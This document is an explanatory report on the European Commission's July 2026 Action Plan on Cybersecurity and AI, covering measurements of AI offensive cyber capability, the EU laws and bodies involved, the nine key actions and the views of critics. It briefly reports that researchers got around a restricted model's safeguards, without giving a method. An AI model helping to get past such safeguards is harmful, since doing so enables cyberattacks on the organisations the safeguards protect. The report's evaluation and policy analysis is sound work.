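# Measures in the European Commission's July 2026 Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence

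## Frontier AI, cyberattacks and the EU rules in force before the plan

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, presented its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2026) 577) on 7 July 2026. The plan sets out how the EU should respond to AI models that can find and attack flaws in software. It makes nine commitments, called key actions, which range from evaluating AI models before release to repairing open source software. Legal obligations come from five earlier EU laws, and the plan adds none. The plan starts from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced AI models available or under development. Companies outside the EU make most of these models, and the Commission expects criminals to gain similar abilities as freely downloadable models improve.

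### How an attack works, and how defenders try to get there first

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider make a program do things its makers never intended, such as run the outsider's commands or reveal a file of passwords. An attacker first finds a vulnerability by studying the program or reading a public notice about it, and then needs an exploit, the code or method that uses the vulnerability to break in. One vulnerability is often not enough, so attackers chain several together. Once inside one machine, they move to others on the same network, then steal data or install ransomware, which locks the victim's files until somebody pays.

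A defender who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker, ideally in private. The maker writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw, and every organisation that runs the software then has to install it. The usual corporate patch cycle is 30 to 60 days, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, published on 21 April 2026 by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. Companies need to test an update and have a way to reverse it, because a bad one can break working systems. Meanwhile, the patch helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the new version of the program with the old one.

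CERT-EU cites an estimate from Google's M-Trends 2026 report that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability in 2018. The latest figure is minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch existed. This average includes only flaws that were exploited, and a few that attackers used in secret for months could lower it considerably, so it does not show that most flaws are attacked before a patch is out.

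Frontier AI speeds up nearly all of an attacker's work, including finding flaws, comparing patched and unpatched versions of software, writing exploits and chaining several flaws into one attack. Defenders can use the same models to search their own code, draft patches and write rules that detect intrusions while a patch is pending. But they still have to check that a reported flaw is real and that the fix does no damage, whereas an attacker needs only one working exploit and can discard the failures.

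*ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, a July note from the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA, 2026), describes a further delay. In many organisations a committee must approve changes to important systems, and it cannot meet in the few minutes that an automated attack may leave. ENISA calls this the "Authority Gap". The note also reports that one unnamed organisation went from about 80 catalogued vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day when it began using tools built on frontier AI. This is a single case, but it shows why finding flaws faster does not by itself improve security.

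### How long a cyber task AI can complete unaided

The Commission relies on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, for the claim that these abilities are growing quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Success rates tell us little once models pass nearly every task, so AISI also measures the length of the tasks.

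AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes the method. AISI has a collection of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's success rates across the collection, AISI calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models in each period, which gives a doubling time for this length.

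AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and, by February 2026, at 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Task length grows nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Leaving any single model out of the calculation moves the later estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups have found similar rates using other tasks. Software engineering data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested offensive cyber skills with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and AISI used 80%, so their task lengths are not comparable, but their growth rates roughly are. These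 rates support the Commission's wording that the doubling takes months rather than years.

The measure began to fail after February because the tasks were too easy. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a restricted release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored far above the earlier trend. The longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted its per-task limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare old and new models, but acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

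AISI has since put more weight on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without touching real systems. A range called The Last Ones reproduces a 32-step attack on a small company network with no active defence, and begins with the attacker already inside. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, reports the newest result. The Zero Energy range has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, whereas both of the company's newer Astra models succeeded in all completed runs. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures their capability rather than what an ordinary customer could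 get them to do. Still, it greatly weakens a common reservation about the spring results, that the target networks were poorly secured.

How long such abilities stay with a few companies depends on how quickly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, catch up. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested on cyber tasks, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. ENISA's July note expected open-weight models to reach the level of the newest frontier models within 9 to 12 months. On either estimate, a company that restricts its best model gives defenders a head start of at most about a year.

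### CERT-EU's analysis and ENISA's incident records

The Commission cites CERT-EU's April analysis mainly for its point that AI already on the market can strengthen Europe's defences. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CERT-EU staff used only publicly available models to build a system of several AI agents, each specialised in one type of flaw. The agents explore a live application, share what they learn, try to exploit the flaws they find and draft a patch for each one they confirm. CERT-EU reports that the system consistently finds real, exploitable vulnerabilities in production-grade software, but gives no count of findings or false alarms. It also concludes that any well-resourced attacker could build the same thing.

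The rest of the analysis cites results from other sources. In one test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two. On CVE-Bench, a set of tests built from real critical vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 13% to 90% in less than a year. A system from the company AISLE found all twelve vulnerabilities that the maintainers of OpenSSL, a heavily audited encryption library, disclosed together in January 2026.

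CERT-EU attributes the large number of old flaws to decades in which software makers spent too little on security. It expects software to end up safer, because each fix is permanent. The danger lies in the years before then, while attackers can still exploit the flaws that remain. Seven of the nine significant incidents that CERT-EU handled in 2025 began with an exploited vulnerability, according to its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*. The sample is small and EU institutions are unusual targets, so the proportion may differ for other organisations.

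*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission cites when it calls AI "a defining element of the threat landscape", covers 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, drawn mostly from open sources. About 77% were denial-of-service attacks, in which activists flood a website with traffic, usually to little effect. Among attempts to get into a system, 60% used phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving access) and 21.3% exploited a vulnerability. Nearly 70% of the vulnerability cases ended in an intrusion, against 27% of the phishing cases, though the outcome of most phishing cases was unclear.

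These data are good support for the plan's heavy emphasis on patching but weaker support for the sentence about AI. The report's leading AI statistic is that AI-supported campaigns "reportedly" made up more than 80% of social engineering (attacks that deceive people) worldwide by early 2025. This does not measure the use of AI to find software flaws, and the data end almost a year before Mythos Preview.

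*ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026), published in September, covers the calendar year 2025. Denial-of-service attacks fell to 51.3% of recorded activity, and unauthorised access made up 39.5%. The new edition's figure for the exploitation of vulnerabilities, 60.4%, is almost certainly not comparable with the 21.3% in the older edition. The older edition's routes of entry add up to 100%, whereas the new one also gives 77.8% for phishing, so its figures cannot be shares of the same total. ENISA recorded continued use of AI by criminals, state-linked groups and disinformation networks, and expects such use to increase, according to its press release for the new edition, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*.

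By November the agency was giving stronger warnings. It said that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation (Euronews, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency*, 2026), and its two-yearly assessment rates the threat level in the EU as "substantial" (Kitson, *European cyber security watchdog*, 2026).

### The five laws the plan builds on

The AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose AI models as models "with systemic risk". Their providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including misuse for cyberattacks, and protect the models against theft and tampering. AI systems used in critical infrastructure fall into a separate high-risk class with its own cybersecurity requirements.

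The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to design their products to be secure and to deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support the products. Some reporting duties apply from September 2026, and the full Act applies from 11 December 2027.

The NIS2 Directive covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and public administration. These organisations must manage the risks to their networks and information systems, and prevent incidents or limit the damage. Because NIS2 is a directive, each Member State has to pass national laws to apply it.

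The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, sets similar rules for banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. They must manage risks to their computer systems, report major incidents, test whether they could withstand an attack and monitor their technology suppliers.

The Cyber Solidarity Act mainly sets up EU mechanisms to help Member States prepare for, detect and respond to large incidents. One of these is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of trusted private companies that Member States can call on.

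The European Commission considers this framework robust to new technology if Member States and companies implement it effectively. Even then, none of the five laws requires an AI company to let European defenders use a restricted model, and none provides people to write and install patches.

### The EU bodies involved

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, has its own laboratories and testing facilities.

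ENISA, a separate agency founded in 2004, advises Member States and companies, prepares certification schemes and runs the European Union Vulnerability Database. It does not police companies, which is the job of national authorities under NIS2. CERT-EU protects only the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies, gathering intelligence on threats and coordinating the response to incidents. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, in Bucharest, manages EU funding for cybersecurity research and deployment. In the NIS Cooperation Group, representatives of the Member States, the Commission and ENISA agree on common, non-binding guidance for national authorities on applying NIS2.

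## The nine key actions, who carries them out and by when

### The plan's legal status

The Action Plan is a Commission Communication, which sets out policy without making law. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the EU's legal instruments as regulations, directives and decisions, which are binding, and recommendations and opinions, which are not. Communications are not on this list; they developed out of practice (EUR-Lex, *EU legal instruments*) and generally present new policy programmes (EUR-Lex, *Atypical acts*). The measures in a Communication should have no direct effect on the Member States (EU Monitor, *Communication*).

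The Commission addressed the plan to the European Parliament, the Council and two advisory committees, none of which has to approve it. In the Council, it goes to the national ministers responsible for telecoms, according to the Dutch government's *Fiche* (2026), an assessment sent to the Dutch parliament in September. The *Fiche* also says that the Commission prepared no impact assessment, the study of costs and expected effects that usually comes with a major legislative proposal.

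Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, security and democracy, confirmed on the day that no new legislation would accompany the plan (Tar, 2026, *EU cybersecurity, AI action plan focuses on implementation, not new legislation*). However, some of the plan relies on laws the EU has not yet adopted. For example, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would give European frontier AI projects priority and a share of the EU's computing resources.

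The Communication often uses the word "must", but its force varies. Member States must put the NIS2 Directive into national law because the directive itself requires it. They "must" also consider the risks from advanced AI when they supervise companies, but the Communication gives the Commission no new way to enforce this. The Communication usually uses "should" for operators of critical infrastructure, who should review their risk management, patch faster and start using AI tools that are already on the market. The Blueprint, the planned guidance on access to restricted models, will create no obligations for the companies that make those models.

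Guidance of this kind can still gain legal weight indirectly. Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to use adequately qualified outside evaluators. In the plan, the European Commission undertakes to propose the criteria for these evaluators. Providers that follow the Code would then have good reason to meet the criteria, even though they are not set out in law.

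### Three pillars and nine key actions

The plan has three pillars with three key actions in each. Pillar 1 covers how to assess the risks of AI models, how European organisations get to use them, and where those organisations can try them out. Pillar 2 is meant to give defenders advice, better ways of handling vulnerabilities, and help with open source software. Under Pillar 3, the Commission wants Europe to produce more of its own AI-based security tools and to have the computing power and trained staff to run them.

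The table follows the wording of the key actions and adds partners from the surrounding text where the Commission names them there.

| Key action | Lead | Partners | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pillar 1** | | | |
| 1. EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cybersecurity | Commission | None named; the capacity is to build on expertise in the Member States | 2027 |
| 2. Blueprint for structured access to advanced AI for cybersecurity | Commission | ENISA | Q4 2026 |
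| 3. Secure platform for testing AI on cybersecurity tasks | ENISA and JRC | Other Commission services, CERT-EU, Europol, sectoral authorities, Member States | Q4 2026 |
| **Pillar 2** | | | |
| 4. Guidance and advisories on AI-powered threats and on using AI securely | ENISA | European supervisory authorities and other EU bodies | As of Q3 2026 |
| 5. Vulnerability management practices and tools fit for AI | Commission, Member States, ENISA and industry jointly | None beyond the joint leads | As of Q3 2026 |
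| 6. First pilot of a Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign | ENISA | Commission, Member States, open source communities, EU bodies, industry | Q4 2026 |
| **Pillar 3** | | | |
| 7. EU Grand Challenge for AI-powered cybersecurity | Commission | European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, ENISA | Q4 2026 |
| 8. Access to the computing capacity of AI Factories | Commission and Member States jointly | None named | None |
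| 9. Training modules on using AI for cybersecurity | Commission | Member States and industry, under the Cybersecurity Skills Academy | Q4 2026 |

ENISA is involved in six of the nine actions. It leads the guidance and the open source campaign, develops the testing platform with the JRC, shares responsibility for vulnerability management, and assists with the Blueprint and the Grand Challenge. Four of these six are due in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission also wants ENISA to decide who may use the testing platform and to collect the results, but the Communication sets aside no extra staff or money for the agency. This is probably the plan's most obvious practical weakness, because a staff shortage there could delay several actions at once.

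Member States do not lead any key action alone. They share the lead on two, on vulnerability management and computing, and help with several others. The body of the text gives them heavier tasks: finishing the implementation of NIS2, taking account of AI in their supervision and updating their national policies on vulnerability disclosure. These tasks affect far more organisations than a pilot campaign would, and the Commission cannot carry them out for the Member States.

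Much of the rest depends on voluntary contributions. The open source campaign will match software projects with sponsors who offer skilled people, AI models or tools. Companies may pledge their existing cyber ranges to the testing platform, whose users must bring their own access to models and pay their own costs. The Skills Academy also relies on pledges from industry and training providers. The Commission and ENISA could therefore meet most of the deadlines by publishing a document or opening a programme, but still achieve little if too few organisations took part.

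Five of the nine actions are dated Q4 2026. The two marked "as of Q3 2026" have a start date but no deadline for completion. *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, reports that Virkkunen announced in a European Parliament debate in July that seven of the nine would begin in the autumn. That matches the table to within a few weeks, with only the evaluation capacity and the access to computing left out.

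The actions differ in what they require by 31 December. The Commission is to "define" the Blueprint, and ENISA and the JRC are to "develop" the testing platform, so it is reasonable to expect a finished document and a platform that organisations can use. The Grand Challenge and the open source pilot only have to be launched. It is hard to see what would count as failure for Key Actions 5 and 8, because Key Action 5 commits four groups to cooperate "in view of" better practices and tools, and in Key Action 8 the Commission only "will aim" to make computing capacity available.

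### The factsheet, the press release and Virkkunen's remarks

The Commission published several shorter accounts of the plan on 7 July, which differ from the Communication on some points. The European Commission's *Factsheet* (2026) is an illustrated summary with one panel for each pillar. Each panel lists two or three goals, followed by the planned steps and their dates. The factsheet names ENISA but omits the JRC and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, so it does not show who builds the testing platform or who supports the Grand Challenge.

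The sources differ most on what will happen with the evaluation capacity in 2027. According to the Communication, the Commission "will support the establishment" of the capacity, with 2027 in brackets, and will launch a call for it at an unspecified time. The factsheet lists 2027 beside "launching a call". The press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the capacity as "expected to be operational in 2027". In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen gave the aim as "operational by 2027", which on a strict reading would mean before the year begins.

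These are different stages of the same project. A call invites organisations to apply for funding or a contract. The Commission then chooses among the applicants and signs an agreement, and the winner hires specialists, obtains equipment and arranges access to the models. These steps usually take many months. If the call opened in early 2027 and everything went quickly, all four texts could be true, except on the strictest reading of Virkkunen's "by". If it opened late in the year, the factsheet would be accurate but the press release would not.

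The Commission formally adopted the Communication, but the wording is loose enough to cover either a call alone or a body that is evaluating models. The press release sets a clearer test, because outsiders can check whether a body is evaluating models by the end of 2027. A call alone would not improve Europe's ability to assess a model released that year.

The Communication gives no date for Key Action 8, but the factsheet seems to. Its third panel has two labels, "As of 2026" and "Q4 2026", for three steps. The Communication sets Q4 2026 for both the Grand Challenge and the training, which leaves "As of 2026" for access to AI Factories, the EU-backed centres that offer computing power and support for AI development. The European Outdoor Group read the panel the same way. But the label gives only a starting year, and the factsheet offers access to the Factories "as they become gradually operational".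 A company that needs computing time cannot tell from either document when it could apply.

The training action is also slightly weaker in the factsheet than in the Communication. According to the Communication, the Commission will work with Member States and industry to "develop" training modules in Q4 2026, while the factsheet says they will "start developing" them. The factsheet's version is more believable, because the plan appeared in July and the modules require agreement among national governments, companies and training providers. Under that version, no course has to be open by the end of the year.

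Virkkunen announced that the Commission would set up the testing platform "already by the end of 2026", whereas Key Action 3 assigns the work to ENISA and the JRC. The two partly overlap, because the JRC is part of the Commission and already manages a platform that it could upgrade for the purpose. Her deadline is firmer than the Communication's, because "set up" implies a finished platform more strongly than "develop" does.

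The body of the Communication describes the Grand Challenge as a competition on AI-assisted vulnerability remediation, which includes analysing a flaw, fixing it and deploying the fix. The Commission says it chose this focus because AI is improving faster at finding flaws than at repairing them. Key Action 7 refers more broadly to "AI-powered cybersecurity solutions", and the press release refers to AI for cybersecurity in general. A company that sells intrusion detection might reasonably think from the press release that it could compete.

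The documents differ mainly in how much they promise about the Blueprint. The stated purpose of Key Action 2 is "to ensure" that European organisations can use advanced AI safely and in good time. Voluntary guidance cannot ensure this, because the provider still decides on access. The press release says more modestly that the guidance will "support" organisations in gaining access, which fits the legal position better.

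Readers who rely on the Commission's website may also count the actions differently. The European Commission's *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026), a news article, has five bullet points under the heading "Key actions" and gives no dates. It merges all of Pillar 2 into one point and all of Pillar 3 into another. The training modules, which are Key Action 9, are missing from the news article, the press release, Virkkunen's remarks and the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the web page from which the public can download the plan.

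### Commitments outside the nine

The Communication contains many commitments that the Commission did not number. Some are details of a key action, such as the revision of guidance on vulnerability disclosure under Key Action 5. Others are separate or add something distinct, and the table below lists the main ones.

| Commitment | Who | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | Commission | None |
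| Explore joint purchasing of access to frontier models | Commission, Member States | None |
| Explore ways to help AI providers share intelligence on threats | ENISA | None |
| Use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for vulnerability scanning and automated attack tests | Member States, "strongly encouraged" | None |
| Build a catalogue of AI-powered services for repairing open source software | ENISA | None |
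| Launch three Horizon Europe research projects on AI for defending against cyberattacks | Commission | End of 2026 |
| Enable investments in cyber and AI companies by the European Innovation Council Fund | Commission | End of 2026, with similar support in 2027 |
| Make the first investment from the Scaleup Europe Fund | The fund | 2026 |
| Set up a European Frontier AI Initiative for research | Commission, France, Germany | None |
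| Consult on a new European body for large equity investments in technology | Commission, Member States, European Investment Bank Group | Already under way |
| Add AI skills to the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework | ENISA | None |
| Create a working group on frontier AI in defence and dual-use systems | Commission, ENISA, European Defence Agency, Member States | None |

The commitments with dates all concern investment and research funding. Most of the money comes from programmes that existed before the plan, such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and the European Innovation Council Fund, which was already buying stakes in technology start-ups. Because the plan partly collects earlier decisions, its dates are more credible, but it changes less than the length of the list suggests. Three dated commitments outside the nine key actions are firmer than Key Action 8,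 which suggests that the numbering does not rank measures by how definite they are.

Besides its part in six key actions, ENISA has three more tasks in this table and is a member of the working group. These three tasks have no deadline, so they are the most likely to be delayed if the agency runs short of staff.

The working group on defence and dual-use systems will examine the security risks of deploying frontier AI in systems that serve both civilian and military purposes. It will bring together ENISA and the European Defence Agency, which helps Member States cooperate on military projects. The Action Plan describes the group in one sentence, and the factsheet, the press release and Virkkunen's remarks do not mention it.

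The Commission gives the group no deadline and does not say whether it will publish its findings, draft rules or only exchange information. In the same part of the plan, the Commission argues that a foreign supplier could suddenly switch off a model on which Europe depends. That would disrupt a hospital's work and could leave an army without a system during a conflict. The plan's only concrete measure against this risk is support for European alternatives.

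### International commitments

A separate chapter covers cooperation outside the EU and has no key action of its own. The Commission reasons that a model released in one country can affect the security of companies and infrastructure everywhere. Since companies outside the EU make most frontier models, the EU also needs other governments' help to influence how those companies test and release them.

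The EU takes part in the G7, and the Commission will work through two of the group's existing working groups, one on digital technology and one on cybersecurity. It wants a common understanding of the cyber risks from advanced AI, and cooperation on standards and model evaluation. It also invites G7 members to support the security of open source software and to help adapt how vulnerabilities are handled. Roccia writes in *A view from Brussels* that the plan follows a recent declaration by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group on strengthening digital resilience.

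The EU will strengthen its existing exchanges with NATO on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI in cyber operations, partly through NATO's forthcoming Centre of Excellence on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission devotes one short sentence to the UN, promising to continue its engagement there.

The Commission also relies on the Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK AI Security Institute coordinates. Government institutes from partner countries and the Commission's own AI Office use the network to develop common methods for evaluating models and to exchange experience. This international commitment has the clearest practical use, because most of the leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU and the new EU capacity is not due before 2027. Until then, the network is one of the few ways for the AI Office to learn from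 people who already do this work. The Communication does not claim that membership brings access to unreleased models or to other institutes' confidential results.

The EU will hold bilateral talks through its existing digital partnerships, digital dialogues and cyber dialogues. The Commission wants to prioritise evaluating models, protecting critical infrastructure, reducing vulnerabilities and improving resilience, "as appropriate". It also plans to encourage a structured dialogue between governments and the leading AI developers on security, evaluation and responsible deployment. It intends the Blueprint to be a basis for international cooperation, which could help providers if other countries adopted similar criteria, since one set of rules would be easier to follow than many.

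None of this has a date, and most of the verbs, such as "continue", "deepen" and "strengthen", describe work already under way. The chapter also does not name any country for talks about access to restricted models, although a government can influence whether a company on its territory may offer a model abroad. Elsewhere in the plan, the Commission acknowledges this risk and asks for contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign authority withdraws access. Those measures would guide Europeans after they lose a model, but the plan does not propose a diplomatic agreement that might prevent the loss.

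### The promise of review

In the conclusion, the Commission promises to "regularly assess the implementation" of the plan and to adapt the actions where necessary. It does not say how often it will carry out these reviews or commit to publishing the results. It also sets no measure of success for the plan as a whole or for any key action.

The Commission itself points to several things it could measure. It wants operators to install patches faster, but gives neither a current installation time nor a target. It wants European organisations to get access to restricted models "without undue delay", and could count how many apply, how many succeed and how long they wait. The open source campaign is to expand "if proven successful", but ENISA and the Commission will have to decide on expansion without having defined success in advance.

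The missing impact assessment makes a later review harder still. It would normally have described the situation before the plan and estimated what each measure should change. Without a starting figure, reviewers could not tell whether a fall in patching times in 2027 was due to the plan, the Cyber Resilience Act or better commercial tools. The Commission can still start collecting figures, and early ones would be the most valuable because the first actions have only just begun. As the text stands, however, a review could report that all nine actions had gone ahead without showing whether European organisations had become harder to attack.

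## What supporters and critics say about the plan

Members of the European Parliament debated the plan with Virkkunen on 7 July, the day the Commission presented it. Roccia reports that members from across the political spectrum largely supported it. Salvatore De Meo, an Italian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), called it "a strategic choice" for the EU's security, according to Eunews' *AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Most of the disagreement is about whether voluntary measures are enough, and whether Europe can defend itself with technology it does not control. Some of the fullest arguments were made in May and June in reaction to Claude Mythos, so they address the problem rather than the Commission's plan.

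### The Commission's case for applying existing law

Virkkunen argues that existing EU laws already cover AI companies, software makers and many of the organisations that run the software. She sees the problem as unfinished implementation, especially of NIS2. The AI Act also gives the Commission strong enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, it can demand access to a model to evaluate it, order the provider to reduce a risk, fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market. These powers were less than a month away when Virkkunen spoke, and a new law would have taken far longer to negotiate.

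Supporters argue that defenders need to coordinate because AI has made exploits cheap and quick to produce. Virkkunen told reporters that a major vulnerability can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market, whereas AI can produce exploits in minutes or hours for little more than the price of computing power. Defenders have to respond just as quickly, but the work is spread across software makers, operators, national authorities and volunteers. Many of them can start using existing AI tools and agree on which flaws to fix first without waiting for legislation.

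The legal half of this argument has support outside the Commission. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, a June 2026 commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, concludes that the legal text already mostly covers the problem. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to providers outside the EU, and open source models lose their partial exemption once they count as a systemic risk.

At a meeting of Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May, some members said that EU rules were not sufficient for the security risks of models such as Mythos, and called for urgent action (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). The Commission's July plan sets out actions but proposes no new rules.

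More specifically, the US-based Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new Action Plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* (2026) points out that the EU designed the reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act before AI sped up the discovery of flaws. Companies may struggle to investigate, confirm and report flaws within the deadlines, and ENISA may struggle to process the reports. Companies must report only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so discoveries alone would not cause the overload. But if attacks rise as the Commission expects, full application of the Act would add to the work. The Commission wants ENISA to prepare its reporting platform for this, although a better platform would not extend the legal deadlines.

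Virkkunen also wants changes to EU law. In the July debate, she asked Parliament to move quickly on the pending revision of the Cybersecurity Act and on the Digital Omnibus, a proposed package meant to simplify EU digital rules, according to the European Outdoor Group.

### The charge that the plan is mostly recommendations

The bluntest criticism came from the press. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) says the Commission can provide little more than advice and talks with American companies about early access. It describes the plan as a patchwork of existing tools and new initiatives, and reports that unnamed critics see in it a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* identifies the Blueprint as the plan's most significant measure. The Blueprint is voluntary, so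 this assessment somewhat supports the critics.

Critics argue that guidance does not change anyone's incentives. An AI company that prefers to limit its model to a small group of users can still do so, and a hospital that needs its systems running will still postpone updates. *Europe Must Sell Intelligence, Not Electrons*, from the newsletter cyberbuilders, warns that "if the reaction stays limited, nothing changes", and tells security teams not to wait for the plan.

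This criticism is fair for the Blueprint and much of the guidance on patching, but less fair for the testing platform and the evaluation capacity, which would be working facilities if the Commission and its partners complete them. The complaint about repackaging is also weaker than it sounds, because an old programme can still be useful if it pays for the right thing. Some companies will welcome the lack of new obligations, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy singles out as important.

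CEPS offers more constructive criticism. It accepts the law but argues that the EU lacks the means to enforce it. CEPS says the AI Office should be able to test a model's offensive cyber abilities in-house instead of relying on what developers report about their own products. ENISA had to petition Anthropic for weeks to get access to Mythos. The planned evaluation capacity partly meets this demand because its results will support the AI Office. But the Commission describes it as a European choice for third-party evaluations, which is different from giving the regulator its own testers.

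CEPS also wants legal duties for platforms that distribute AI models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. It gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose app Italy banned in early 2025. People could still download the model's parameters, including through Hugging Face. The Commission's plan contains no measures for such platforms. Legal duties would probably stop casual users more than criminals because, as CEPS notes, copies also spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks.

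### Dependence as the deeper problem

Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the EPP, said in the July debate that Europe's dependency "is not primarily about AI models" but about the infrastructure they rely on. She said that Europe has strong AI research but too few companies at the frontier. On this view, better guidance on how to apply for an American model might help a European bank get access sooner, but it would not reduce the dependency, because the model would still run on foreign infrastructure under foreign law.

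The German Marshall Fund's article *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes events in June that illustrate the argument. ENISA obtained access to Mythos 5 early in the month. Soon afterwards, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend all non-US nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A limited group regained access to Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, less than a week before the Commission presented its plan.

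The Record adds that EU companies hold about 15% of the European cloud market, down from roughly 29% in 2017, while three non-European companies hold more than 70%. It also compares two sums in the plan, €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity and €100 million for defence technology companies, with the roughly $125 billion that Meta expected to invest in 2026. The two sums together are less than 0.3% of Meta's figure. The comparison is only a rough guide to the difference in scale, because Meta's figure covers all of the company's capital spending and the EU pays for computing centres from other budgets.

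The Commission largely shares this diagnosis and itself warns of a foreign switch-off. It puts the cost of sovereign frontier AI at hundreds of billions of euros and says that public money can cover only part of it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the plan is an adequate response to the problem the Commission describes. Measured against that description, the plan falls short, because the large equity fund the Commission is counting on was still under consultation in July.

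The German Marshall Fund article concludes that full technological sovereignty is neither achievable nor a practical goal. It expects Europe to move sensitive national security data to European systems while businesses keep using American technology. It calls for a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over access before a cut-off. This would address the American decision more directly than the Blueprint can, but it depends on the US government being willing to accept limits on its freedom to act.

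techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, warns in its briefing *EU Commission publishes Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the plan's emphasis on sovereignty could sideline non-EU firms. It is somewhat reassured by the promised cooperation with the G7, NATO and the evaluation network that the UK coordinates.

### Regulation or investment: the split in Parliament

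Parliament had been asking for a plan since the spring. The liberal Renew Europe group initiated a debate on 19 May, called Europe a "digital colony" and said it must rely less on foreign cloud services, AI and chips (Aziz-Rohlje (2026), in *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat*). The EPP, the Socialists and Democrats, Renew and The Left wanted a new European strategy, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). Michał Wawrykiewicz, a Polish member of the EPP, asked for one "dedicated to AI-powered cyber threats". Marilena Raouna, speaking for the Council, described AI as "an asset and a risk" (AgenSIR's *EU Parliament*).

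The conservative ECR group agreed on the urgency, but its statement on the debate, *Europe must strengthen cybersecurity without repeating the mistakes of overregulation*, asks that new rules not damage Europe's competitiveness or fundamental freedoms.

By July, members agreed that a strategy was needed and that Europe should depend less on foreign AI and cloud providers. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of Renew, warned companies that hackers using the latest models "will try to put you out of business". Members disagreed about what holds Europe back. According to the European Outdoor Group's summary, some blame excessive regulation and others blame insufficient investment. Roccia describes the disagreement as a choice between deregulation and better enforcement of existing rules, and adds that members widely favoured using public procurement to create demand for European technology.

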